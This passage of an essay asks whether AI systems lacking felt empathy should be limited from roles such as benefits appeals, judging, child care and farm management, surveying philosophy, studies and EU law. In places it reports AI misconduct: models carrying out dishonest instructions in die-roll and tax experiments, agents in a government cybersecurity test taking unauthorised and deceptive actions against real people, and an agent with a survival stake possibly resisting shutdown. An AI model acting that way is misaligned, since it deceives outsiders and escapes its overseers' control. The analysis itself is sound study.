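Other researchers think the standard dilemmas are too abstract to reveal the deficit. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separates physical harm from emotional distress, and reports that psychopathy does change people's judgements about frightening others. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which participants sorted misdeeds into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, knowing in advance that half belonged in each group. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their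 answers. Overall psychopathy didn't predict worse performance, but its emotional component did. So a clever person can often work out the expected answer without the feeling that leads most people to it, and the same could be true of a language model. A model that says the right thing about a choking neighbour in a written test may still fail to help one in the middle of another task.

The comparison fails when it comes to motives. A human psychopath is dangerous because he wants money, sex or power for himself and lacks an inhibition that stops most people from hurting others to get them. We have no reason to think the hospital's program wants any of these things. Its goals come from its developers and users, so it is more like an unscrupulous assistant, and how dangerous it is depends a great deal on who directs it.

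The law mostly doesn't restrict people who lack empathy until they do something wrong. US courts normally hold psychopathic people responsible for their crimes, as Marshall and colleagues note, but nobody goes to prison simply for scoring high on a psychopathy checklist. We wait because people have a right to liberty, because we predict badly who will offend, and because the threat of punishment restrains even those who don't care about their victims. AI systems don't deserve the same patience, because a hospital that declines to install a program takes away nobody's liberty, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a program.

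The law already requires people to qualify for some roles before they take them up. A surgeon must qualify before she operates on anyone, but her examiners assess her knowledge, skill and record, not how much she feels. That precedent supports testing a system's conduct before integration, but gives little support to testing for empathy as such.

### Bloom's objection

Affective empathy may not even improve conduct. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that it focuses our concern on one person and leads us to neglect everyone else. We feel more for people who are near, attractive or similar to us, and more for one named child than for a thousand anonymous ones. Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants heard about Sheri, a girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and could move her up the list ahead of children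 who needed it more. About a third moved her up when asked to stay objective, but most did after imagining how she felt.

On the ward, a nurse who responds to the man who is weeping may neglect a sicker patient who is quiet. A program that ranks bells by oxygen level won't make that mistake. (People who claim that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers reason in a similar way about fear and anger.)

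This is a good reason not to make affective empathy a general requirement for roles that involve dividing help between people, but it isn't a reason to do without care. Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, a concern for other people's good guided by reasoning, and Sheri's case troubles only someone who cares about the other children. A program that feels nothing can still be unfair, because it learns from human writing, in which some people get far more sympathy than others, and may reproduce that pattern.

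### What happens when people delegate to machines

If an AI system resembles an unscrupulous assistant, we should look at what people ask of it and whether it refuses. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that examined both. In the basic task, participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number they reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they told a machine exactly what to report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train the machine, about half were, and when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were.

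The machine in these conditions did as instructed, so it was the people who became less honest. A dial let them profit without having to state a lie. A caring machine might have refused to cooperate, but a differently designed dial would also have prevented the dishonesty.

The comparison with human assistants is more relevant to the argument from conduct. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to language models and to 975 human agents, whom they paid for following instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, three of the four models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. In another version, cheating meant underreporting income on which participants owed a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions and the models 60% to 95%.

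Many of the humans therefore had a restraint that the models lacked. It may not have been empathy, because misreporting a die roll has no visible victim. Someone may refuse to do it because she doesn't want to think of herself as a cheat, so "scruple" seems a better word.

The researchers then tried to restrain the models with three kinds of message. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an explicit prohibition on misreporting. The prohibition worked best, particularly when it came at the end of the user's instructions. This directly supports the argument from conduct, because someone can write "do not misreport die rolls" only after foreseeing that models might misreport them. The general reminder would have to cover the cases nobody foresaw,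 and it was less effective.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may behave differently, but not necessarily better, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published evidence from much newer models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity problem. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised actions, some of them deceptive, against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

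AISI describes a mix of causes, not simply psychopathy in a machine. The agents kept pursuing a difficult goal, and in a number of runs a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Staff had allowed open access to the internet, and their monitoring wasn't designed to work in real time. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't been sure that models with alignment training (training in the values and limits their developers intend) needed to be told.

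Badly set goals explain much of this conduct. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", after the spirit in folk tales who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the problem properly. Poor supervision explains why the conduct could continue over several days, but not why it started. A conscientious employee with an impossible task, no supervisor and no rule against deceiving strangers would normally still not deceive them, so something was also missing in the agent.

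Yet a lack of felt concern can't be all that was missing. AISI found unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%), but none in the other five models' 44 runs combined. People who believe that AI systems feel nothing believe it of all seven models, and something the models share can't explain the difference between them. That difference must come from their training, their abilities or the details of the runs. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents were treating the situation as fiction, and if they were, their deception would be no more callous than deceiving a character in a game.

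A decision-maker can act without knowing what the agents lacked, because AISI's remedies would all have helped in any case. They are to check that the task is solvable, restrict internet access, watch runs live, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. Where people can apply such controls, the danger from a missing scruple is manageable. The program on the woman's tablet is harder to control this way because it harms her neighbour by doing nothing, so a monitor that looks for forbidden actions will not find one.

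### Harm to those who can't complain

The man in the next bed, if he survives, can complain. So can his family, and the supplier will then learn that its program has a blind spot. Animals can't complain, so the supplier doesn't get this warning when its program harms them. Suppose a farm puts a program in charge of heating and ventilation in a shed of 20,000 chickens, with the goal of producing meat as cheaply as possible. Warming fresh air in winter costs money, so the program lets in less of it, which hardly affects the birds' weight. Ammonia from the droppings builds up and inflames their eyes. The program's feedback consists of weights and fuel bills, and both look excellent. If the developers retrain it on those results, it will learn to do the same in every shed they supply. Tests of what a model writes about animals wouldn't catch this either, because the program doesn't write anything.

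A stockman who walks through the shed feels the ammonia in his own eyes. If he cares about the birds, he may open the vents, even though they won't thank him and the owner may complain about the cost. This is care in the strict sense, and it matters here because nothing else is available to correct the problem. Animals are therefore one of the clearest cases for the argument from conduct.

Poultry sheds also show how poorly human care can perform. Stockmen have to control costs too, and people ran sheds with bad air long before any program did. A program with an ammonia sensor and a firm upper limit could protect the birds when no stockman is there. Someone would have to care enough to have the sensor installed and the limit set, but that person could be a legislator or a supermarket buyer who never enters the shed. Affective empathy is an unreliable source of such concern. Bloom compares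 empathy to a spotlight, and people direct it at dogs much more readily than at fish. A machine that copied human feeling faithfully would therefore neglect fish much as we do.

A farm or regulator that puts a system in such a role can't wait for complaints. It needs inspectors who check the animals directly from the first day. Infants and people with advanced dementia need similar protection, although they usually at least have relatives.

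### Building the missing quality in

Developers could try to make an uncaring system care instead of keeping it out. Graves and Compson favour this for health care. They agree with critics that purely robotic care of the elderly would be dystopian, but they regard some robotic care as inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible. They also report an objection by Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather, who argue that a machine with cognitive empathy alone would be well equipped to manipulate people. For example, a program that can tell when a patient is lonely could use that knowledge to sell her something as well as to comfort her.

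Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the same worry in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out affect. They propose making artificial agents vulnerable in some way, so that the agents have something at stake themselves and can learn from it to respond to harm to others. The stockman with stinging eyes shows why this might help. But psychopaths are vulnerable too, so the difficult step is getting from an agent's response to its own harm to a response to other people's. An agent with a stake in its own survival might also resist when staff try to switch it off, and if the project fully succeeded, the hospital would own something that can suffer.

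Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in August 2025 that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts", because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts. Maternal care is also an awkward model for a public role. On a hospital ward, a mother puts her own child ahead of the other children, and she decides what is good for her child without asking, whereas adult patients generally want to be asked.

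Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has tried an approach that depends less on feeling. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values it wants the models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and it asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect. Part of the reasoning is that rules fail in situations their writers didn't anticipate, which is also the starting point of the argument from conduct. But Anthropic asks Claude to give even higher priority, for now, to not undermining human oversight, because training may have failed to instil the intended values. The company therefore doesn't ask anyone to rely on its models' care alone. This caution looks sensible given that Anthropic also made Mythos 5. Whatever part the constitution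 played in that model's training, a developer can describe good values without succeeding in instilling them.

Even if developers built a program that reliably acted with care on every ward, somebody would still have decided what caring conduct is. Paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* raises this objection. The Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical* (2026) quotes the passage in which Leo XIV argues that making AI more moral won't suffice when only a handful of people decide what its morality is, and that AI tends to give more power to those who already have economic advantages. His argument is about who should make these choices. It doesn't support leaving care out, since a program built without care also reflects somebody's choices.

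When the man on the ward asks for his dead wife, one nurse will tell him gently that she has died, and another will ask him what she was like. If his family dislikes either answer, they can raise it with the nurse. If a supplier decides how its AI system will answer in 500 hospitals, the answer may well be kind, but his family and the nurses will have no say in it unless someone gives them one.

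## Reasons for limits that remain when the system performs well

Once a system does a job as well as the people it would replace, the argument from conduct no longer supports excluding it. Some critics would still exclude it from certain roles. Their reasons concern who makes a decision and how, so the best way to test them is to compare a human and a machine that reach the same result.

### One refusal, two deciders

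An unemployed woman lives on a means-tested benefit. The benefits office stops her payments because she missed two appointments, and she appeals. She explains that she spent five weeks in another town, where her mother was dying, and opened none of her post until after the funeral. Under the rules, the office must restore the payments if she had a good reason for missing the appointments. Even if she did not, it may restore them if stopping them would cause undue hardship.

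Suppose an officer refuses a woman's appeal. He writes to her that she could have telephoned, that she also missed appointments in each of the two previous years, and that her savings will cover a month's rent. Another officer might reasonably have allowed the appeal, but this refusal is within the rules. Now suppose that a program decides appeals instead, and it refuses hers with the same letter, word for word. The program and the officers each get 3% of their decisions wrong over a year. The refusal leaves her equally poor in both cases. If she has lost something by being refused by a program, it must be something other than money or accuracy.

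Even when an AI system performs well, letting it decide seems to lose something of value in some cases but little in others. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and has little reason to mind whether a doctor or a program made it. But using a robot judge seems to sacrifice something even if its sentences are less biased than a human's, and Tasioulas suggests that part of the loss is reciprocity among fellow citizens.

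The woman's appeal has elements of both. Whether she missed the appointments is a question of fact, like whether a patient has a tumour. Deciding how far a dying mother excuses someone for not telephoning is more like sentencing. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) includes decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens among the morally important decisions that people will increasingly hand to machines.

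### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make an objection to autonomous weapons that extends to other roles. Even a machine that always chose correctly, they argue, wouldn't choose for the right reasons. They discuss a soldier who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's race. He kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but something is still wrong with what he does.

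Suppose someone similar works in a benefits office. He dislikes the woman's accent, decides to refuse her before reading her letter, and then looks for valid grounds and finds them. Most people would say he wronged her, even though everything he writes to her is true and a fair officer might have refused her too.

This supports a limit on machines only if two premises hold. The first is that anyone who makes a serious decision about another person should make it for the reasons that make it right. The second is that machines can't act for reasons at all. Purves and colleagues draw on accounts in which acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act, and they hold that machines have no such attitudes.

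But unlike the prejudiced officer, who acts for a bad reason, the program acts for no reason, and it isn't obvious that this wrongs anyone. Purves and colleagues address this with the example of a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral considerations behind them. An army will always fail to screen out a few such people, but Purves and colleagues think that deliberately sending large numbers of them to war would be a different matter, and that deploying autonomous weapons resembles doing so. Many people will agree about killing. It is harder to feel the same alarm about an office that recruits accurate, polite officers who don't care about applicants, perhaps because such officers already seem common.

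The main objection to such limits is that human officials often apply rules without feeling, and are supposed to. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Officials give up much of their discretion in return for job security and less personal blame. This also helps protect applicants from an officer who dislikes their accent. If only people moved by concern for each applicant could decide appeals, the office would have few staff left, and they might favour the applicants who moved them most.

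A defender can reply that a dutiful official does act for a reason. The official may think the rules are fair, or that applying them is a duty owed to the public. This takes moral understanding but no affective empathy. The reply is sound, but it makes the woman's loss smaller, because she has lost only a decision-maker who believed in the rules, and she had no guarantee of one before. Courts in many countries will overturn a decision that an official made for an improper purpose, but they don't check whether the official believed in the proper one.

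John Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) suggests a more radical objection. It defends "ethical behaviourism", a view close to Turing's about thought: if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we should grant it the same status. Danaher is writing about what people owe to robots, but applied to officials, his view would imply that if a program responds to every relevant consideration as a conscientious officer would, we needn't ask what is going on inside it. One reply, as with the chatbot's kind words, is that training on human decisions already explains the program's behaviour. The behaviourist's standard is also harder to meet than it looks, because producing the same letter as the officer once isn't enough. A conscientious officer would change his mind if the woman sent him a phone bill showing that she had tried to call, defend the refusal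 to her face, and admit it if he had misread the dates. The program would have to do all of this reliably.

Accuracy can also be a form of respect. Suppose the office handles 10,000 appeals a year, and officers wrongly refuse 300 of them while an improved program wrongly refuses 100. The program gives 200 more people a year the money they are entitled to. It would be odd to say that the office would respect those 200 people more by having a human wrongly refuse them. Purves and colleagues argue similarly that an autonomous weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against it, but that other considerations can outweigh this, for example if the weapon made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. They also limit their argument to decisions about life and death.

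The argument therefore justifies a presumption in favour of human decision-makers, and that presumption should be stronger when the stakes are higher. In a benefits appeal, it is little more than a tie-breaker, so the office should keep its officers if the program is no more accurate, costs the same and takes just as long.

### Somebody to answer for it

When the woman calls about the officer's letter, she can ask to speak to him, tell him that her mother died on the fourteenth, and ask what he would have done in her place. He may give a bad answer or hang up, but he is someone to whom her question makes sense.

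Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), compares algorithms to imaginary beings that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. Like Stewart, she ties moral understanding to the capacity to feel, and she concludes that an algorithm lacks the understanding that moral responsibility requires. Robert Sparrow makes a different argument in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He argues that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that the force of what someone says about it depends partly on the speaker's life. If the officer says, "I lost my father last year and I still made my appointments," the reply is unkind, but he has some standing to make it, whereas the same sentence would be false if the program said it.

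Both philosophers give reasons to think that a program can't be responsible for a decision. A critic can turn this into an argument about roles by adding that a decision to cut off someone's income should be made by a person who can answer for it. If a program rejects an appeal against such a decision, the critic concludes, nobody is responsible for the outcome.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the office can make somebody else answer for the refusal. The head of appeals already answers for the work of junior officers whose letters she never reads. Schmitz and Bryson develop this point for public offices generally, using the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people mistake a machine for a moral agent. In their view, AI doesn't make such sinks inevitable, and when one appears, it is because someone designed the system or the office badly.

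They also hold that only humans should count as moral agents, but they rely less on feeling than Véliz does. An institution controls its members through reward and penalty, so it needs members who can't help minding the penalty. An official who takes bribes risks his job, rank and liberty, and he can't switch off his dislike of prison. Engineers can build a program that responds to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response, and anyone with access can delete the program's memory of a reprimand.

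Some people would try to make the machine itself answerable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should build them to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed in 2004 that a program could be accountable for what it does without being responsible for it. People could sanction the program by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson answer that these measures only remove a fault, and that nobody who swats a fly thinks he is holding it responsible. Their answer is convincing about deletion, but less so about a robot that corrects itself when people blame it, since correction is one of the main purposes of blame. But the woman also wants somebody to accept that he did this to her, and a better program wouldn't give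 her that.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Other researchers ask whether anyone should build machines with moral abilities. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined supporters' reasons for doing so and found none good enough. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, which would let research continue. In *Making moral machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that machines are entering social settings in which they will need moral skills. They wanted the debate to move on to which skills a machine should have, where people should use it, and with what safeguards. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* makes the stronger claim that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgements.

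The appeals program supports Formosa and Ryan on one point, because a machine that is merely safe, in the way a toaster is, can't do this job. The program has to treat a dying mother as a better excuse than a flat phone battery. If the developers leave hardship out to avoid moral questions, they still answer one of them by giving hardship no weight.

But a machine can have moral skills without being a moral agent. Even if a program could weigh hardship better than any officer, the woman would still have nobody to ask why she was refused. Formosa and Ryan's argument is a good reason to build moral skills into the program and perhaps to let it advise, but it doesn't meet the demand for someone who answers for the decision.

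### When a public office may use AI

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for legitimate use of AI in a bureaucracy, and each would change how the benefits office works.

Schmitz and Bryson's first condition is a clear and just line of accountability that ends with humans. A line can be clear without being just, as when an office makes a junior officer sign 200 refusals a day and blames him for the bad ones. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. He can lose his job over a decision he has no real power to change. Schmitz and Bryson require that whoever answers for a decision also has discretion over it.

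People must also be able to verify that the system works correctly. They don't need to understand its internal workings if they can check its output against the file. An officer can confirm in a minute that the woman missed two appointments. But to check whether the program gave her hardship the right weight, he has to read her letter and weigh it himself, which is most of the work of deciding the appeal. When a decision depends on judgement, the need to check it removes much of the saving that made the program attractive.

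The remaining condition is that AI must not damage either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy means faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives pass, and stewardship means keeping the state able to serve the public over the long term. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's idea that stewardship depends on officials having different moral temperaments. Among forty appeals officers, some will be strict and some lenient. One of them may notice that half of the missed appointments happened because letters went to old addresses, and complain until somebody fixes the problem. If one program handles every appeal, nobody reads enough letters to notice. A new minister can also cut people off more easily, because he can have the program changed without winning over forty officers.

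This last danger harms every citizen, including the woman, even if her own appeal was fair. Forty copies of a compassionate program would pose the same danger, so it doesn't depend on what the program lacks.

Schmitz and Bryson reason about institutions and don't report a trial, so they show that an office could keep its officials answerable, but not whether offices will pay to do it. An office that does would satisfy the answerability argument, which requires a named person with the power to change the program's decisions and a further appeal to people who look at the case afresh. A further appeal to the same program would achieve very little because copies share their mistakes, whereas a second officer would make at least some different ones.

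### Judged by someone who could be judged

The officer who refused the woman could lose his own job next year, miss an appointment and have to write the same kind of letter. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this possibility is valuable in itself. Under their ideal of *role-reversibility*, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A judge then has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and citizens govern themselves by applying to each other the rules they all live under. Their main example is the criminal jury. A program can't go to prison or go hungry, so it fails the requirement however good its verdicts are. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be put on trial.

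Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later confirmed, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that they would keep some kinds of judgement for humans even if machines produced better results by every measure. Their claim is therefore stronger than the one about right reasons, which greater accuracy can outweigh.

Many human judges don't meet the ideal either. A citizen who rules on asylum claims will never have to seek asylum in her own country. A senior official with a secure post and rich parents could one day claim benefits, but it's very unlikely. If a bare possibility of trading places is enough, it can't do much to make a judge humble. But the requirement disqualifies many humans if the possibility has to be realistic. The best reply is that people, unlike programs, can at least come closer to the ideal, for example by drawing juries from the whole population.

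Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises the deeper objection that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. A democracy may need role-reversibility only while humans do the judging.

The strength of this objection depends on the purpose in question. If the purpose is to stop judges from being harsher than they would want others to be with them, inspectors could measure how harsh the program is and have it corrected. If the purpose is self-rule, the human decision is harder to replace. Citizens can vote for the people who write the benefit rules, but the rules specify only "undue hardship", and someone has to decide whether the woman's month of savings makes her hardship bearable. If the program decides that, no citizen has, even if citizens voted on the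 wording. So Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply is strong where the law is precise but weaker where it leaves room for judgement.

People might also consent to a machine. Say the office lets the woman choose between the program, which will decide tomorrow, and an officer, who will take nine weeks. With rent due, she chooses the program. Overruling her to protect her own standing as a citizen would be high-handed. But her choice is poor evidence that she doesn't mind a machine, since the alternative was nine weeks without money. To learn what applicants prefer, the office would have to offer both at the same speed. And if self-rule is something citizens have together, one applicant can't give it up on behalf of the rest. Some countries already treat a similar choice as partly the individual's, since they let defendants give up a jury and be tried by a judge alone, although that judge is also a human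 being who could be a defendant.

Role-reversibility would justify requiring a human to make the final judgement, while still allowing programs to sort files and check facts. The argument is most persuasive for criminal trials, where citizens can send one another to prison. It is weaker for benefits appeals but still applies, because the state is deciding whether to leave one of its citizens without an income.

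### Mercy and the hope that people change

The officer could have restored the woman's payments even though he thought her excuse was poor. He chose not to, but an opponent of the program may say that her case was at least decided by a person who could have spared her.

Leo XIV makes this objection in paragraphs 102 and 103 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the passage in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, he warns against fully delegating important decisions about employment, credit, public services or a person's reputation to automated systems. He writes that such systems do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness", or the hope that people can change.

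Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect mercy with role-reversibility, since a judge who might one day need mercy has a reason to show it. They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and think it can't be automated, even in principle. Suppose the office tries to automate it by adding a rule that excuses anyone who has lost a parent in the past two months. The woman now qualifies, so an officer who restores her payments is giving her what she is entitled to. The rule is good, but applying it isn't mercy, because mercy is for people who have no claim to it. Tasioulas likewise lists mercy among the important values to which nobody has a right. However many exceptions developers add, some people will still fall just outside them.

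This reasoning works better against a program that follows written rules than against one that learns from examples. Suppose officers spare eight of every 100 people they could properly refuse, and the office trains a program on ten years of their decisions until it also spares eight in 100, almost always the same people the officers would spare. A defender of Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would say that nobody has shown those people mercy. The eight might answer that they have their payments back. The argument shows that a program can't *be* merciful, but it leaves open whether a program can do what merciful people would do.

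Human mercy is also uneven. Officers may spare people who write moving letters or who remind them of their sisters, much as Batson's participants favoured Sheri. The program might treat a woman who writes badly more fairly. Tasioulas partly defends uneven decisions. When values conflict, there may be several acceptable answers and no single best one, so some of the variation between judges isn't error. He criticises proposals that treat a bail decision as a forecast of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, because the gravity of the charge and the effect on the accused's dependants also matter. But he accepts that judges' freedom to differ has to be balanced against treating like cases alike. If two women send the same letter and only one gets the lenient officer, the other can fairly complain.

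The hope that people change is the hardest part of mercy to hand over to a program. The woman has missed appointments three years running. Suppose the program accurately estimates from past cases that 40 in 100 people with her record will miss another within a year. If she promises to attend, an officer can trust her without disputing that estimate. His trust gives her a new reason to turn up, and he can't tell from the past cases how much difference it will make, because most of those people never got a second chance.

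The office could give second chances to a random sample of applicants, see who attends, and train the program on the results. The program might then learn that people given a second chance often attend. But people might well feel less bound by a promise to a program than by a promise to a person. The officer in this case was capable of hope, yet he read the same record as the program and counted it against her. If officers spare 8% of people like her and the program spares none, she has lost an 8% chance of being spared. If the program also spares 8%, it is harder to say what she has lost, and some applicants wouldn't miss it.

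Only people who are about to get a refusal need mercy, so the argument gives no reason to stop the program from *granting* appeals on its own. It supports requiring a person who can make exceptions to consider each case before a refusal takes effect. This fits Leo XIV's wording, which is directed at full delegation. If the program could safely grant 4,000 of the office's 10,000 appeals, the officers would have more time for the other 6,000.

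### Where a further appeal is not enough

The cheapest arrangement for the office would be to let the program decide every appeal, name the head of appeals as answerable for it, and let anyone it refuses go on to a tribunal of three people. This would satisfy the answerability argument, provided the head could have the program changed and the tribunal could overrule it.

A further appeal to a tribunal wouldn't satisfy the arguments from role-reversibility and mercy, because many people never use one. If 10 of every 100 people refused go to the tribunal, the program's decision is final for the other 90. People who need mercy may also be especially unlikely to ask for it. The woman lost her payments because she was sitting with her mother and not opening her post, so a letter about her right to a tribunal would have gone unopened too. These two arguments therefore imply that the program should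 have no part in the final decision on refusals that depend on judgement. The office can still use it to check dates, chase missing documents and grant strong appeals, since none of the four arguments supports excluding it entirely.

Bringing back an officer to review each refusal helps only if he makes the decision himself. If he signs because the program is usually right, he refuses the woman without considering her mother's death. How often human reviewers do this is an empirical question. To decide for himself, he needs enough time to read her letter and the authority to restore her payments.

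## Kinds of limit, and which suits which role

There are many possible limits between banning programs from the benefits office and having an officer sign whatever they draft. Which one to choose depends mostly on the role.

### Five questions about a role

1. *How much discretion does the role need?* Discretion is freedom to choose among several acceptable decisions. Where a rule settles the case, anyone can check a program's answer against the rule. Where it doesn't, the arguments from mercy and role-reversibility apply, along with the worry about cases nobody foresaw.
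2. *How vulnerable is the affected being?* A mistake that costs a rich man an afternoon may cost a poor woman her flat. Vulnerable people are also easier to manipulate.
3. *Can anyone undo an error?* If so, people can let a system in and learn from its mistakes. If not, they need most of their evidence beforehand.
4. *Is a relationship part of what the role provides?* A courier's job is done when the parcel arrives. A carer also gives a child somebody to be attached to, so checking that the child is fed and safe leaves out part of the job.
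5. *Can the affected being object?* Complaints are the cheapest way to find a fault, and without them somebody has to go and look.

The table applies these questions to six roles. The answers are rough.

| Role | Discretion | Vulnerability | Can anyone undo an error? | Relationship | Can they object? | Limits that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator of business letters | Some, over wording | Low | Usually, with a corrected letter | No | Yes, if they notice | Disclosure, liability |
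| Driver | Little, outside emergencies | High for pedestrians and cyclists | Not a death | Rarely | Usually too late | Licensing, then staged admission |
| Benefits officer | High in hardship cases | High | A late payment yes, an eviction often not | Slight | Yes, but many never appeal | Human decision on refusals that need judgement |
| Criminal judge | High | High | Not years in prison | Slight | Yes, with a lawyer | Human decision on verdict and sentence |
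| Young child's carer | High, all day | Very high | Often not | Yes, centrally | Barely | Exclusion as main carer, design rules for devices that help |
| System managing farm animals | Moderate | Very high | Not for the animal | Slight | No | Licensing, fixed safety limits, inspection |

Adding up the answers as points would be a mistake, because the judge and the farm system would both get high totals but need different limits. A defendant has a lawyer and can appeal, and the main dispute is over who should decide his case. Chickens have neither protection, and as far as we know they don't mind who controls the vents as long as the air is clean, so an inspector with an ammonia meter would do more for them than a person who confirms each ventilation setting from an office.

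The answers also change with the setting. A translator at an asylum interview might turn "they took my brother" into "they arrested my brother". The official and the applicant share no language, so neither will notice the change. A limit should therefore apply to a function in a particular setting, because a job title is too broad.

Some laws already sort tasks by how much discretion they involve. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets a machine issue an administrative decision by itself only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many for courts and public benefits. Article 6(3) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural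 task and poses no significant risk. A supplier can't use this exemption just by splitting a program into small pieces. Guidance from the European Commission describes an AI system for courts that finds similar cases, identifies patterns of legal reasoning in them and drafts text for the decision. The guidance classes the combination as high-risk because the joint output may influence the outcome.

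### Excluding a system from a role

An exclusion is the strictest limit, and Article 5 of the AI Act is the best-known example in force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality. Two new bans cover sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

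Most of the practices Article 5 prohibits would be wrong even without computers. For example, a salesman who exploits a customer's dementia wrongs her whether or not he uses software. Article 5 therefore mostly enacts Weizenbaum's minimal rule, that nobody should use computers to do what people ought not do, and does little to enact his stronger one.

Article 5's ban on inferring the emotions of employees and students is an exception because it keeps machines out of something people should do. A good teacher, for example, works out how her pupils feel all day long. But working out what someone feels is cognitive empathy, so the ban restricts machines that exercise a kind of empathy, rather than machines that lack it. It does not apply to uses for medical or safety reasons. California has passed a similar law, AB 1883, which applies to workplace surveillance tools from January 2027.

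An exclusion doesn't depend on tests catching rare failures or on tired reviewers staying alert. It suits a role in which errors are permanent and the relationship is much of what the person receives, such as a small child's main carer. But suppliers can evade it by renaming the product. If the law bans robot nannies, a company may sell a "learning companion", and some parents will leave a child with it for nine hours a day. An exclusion can also outlast its justification, because nobody builds up a record of how newer systems perform in a role they can't enter. The AI Act reduces this problem by exempting research and testing before a system reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

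### Requiring a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has contained a form of human decision requirement since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

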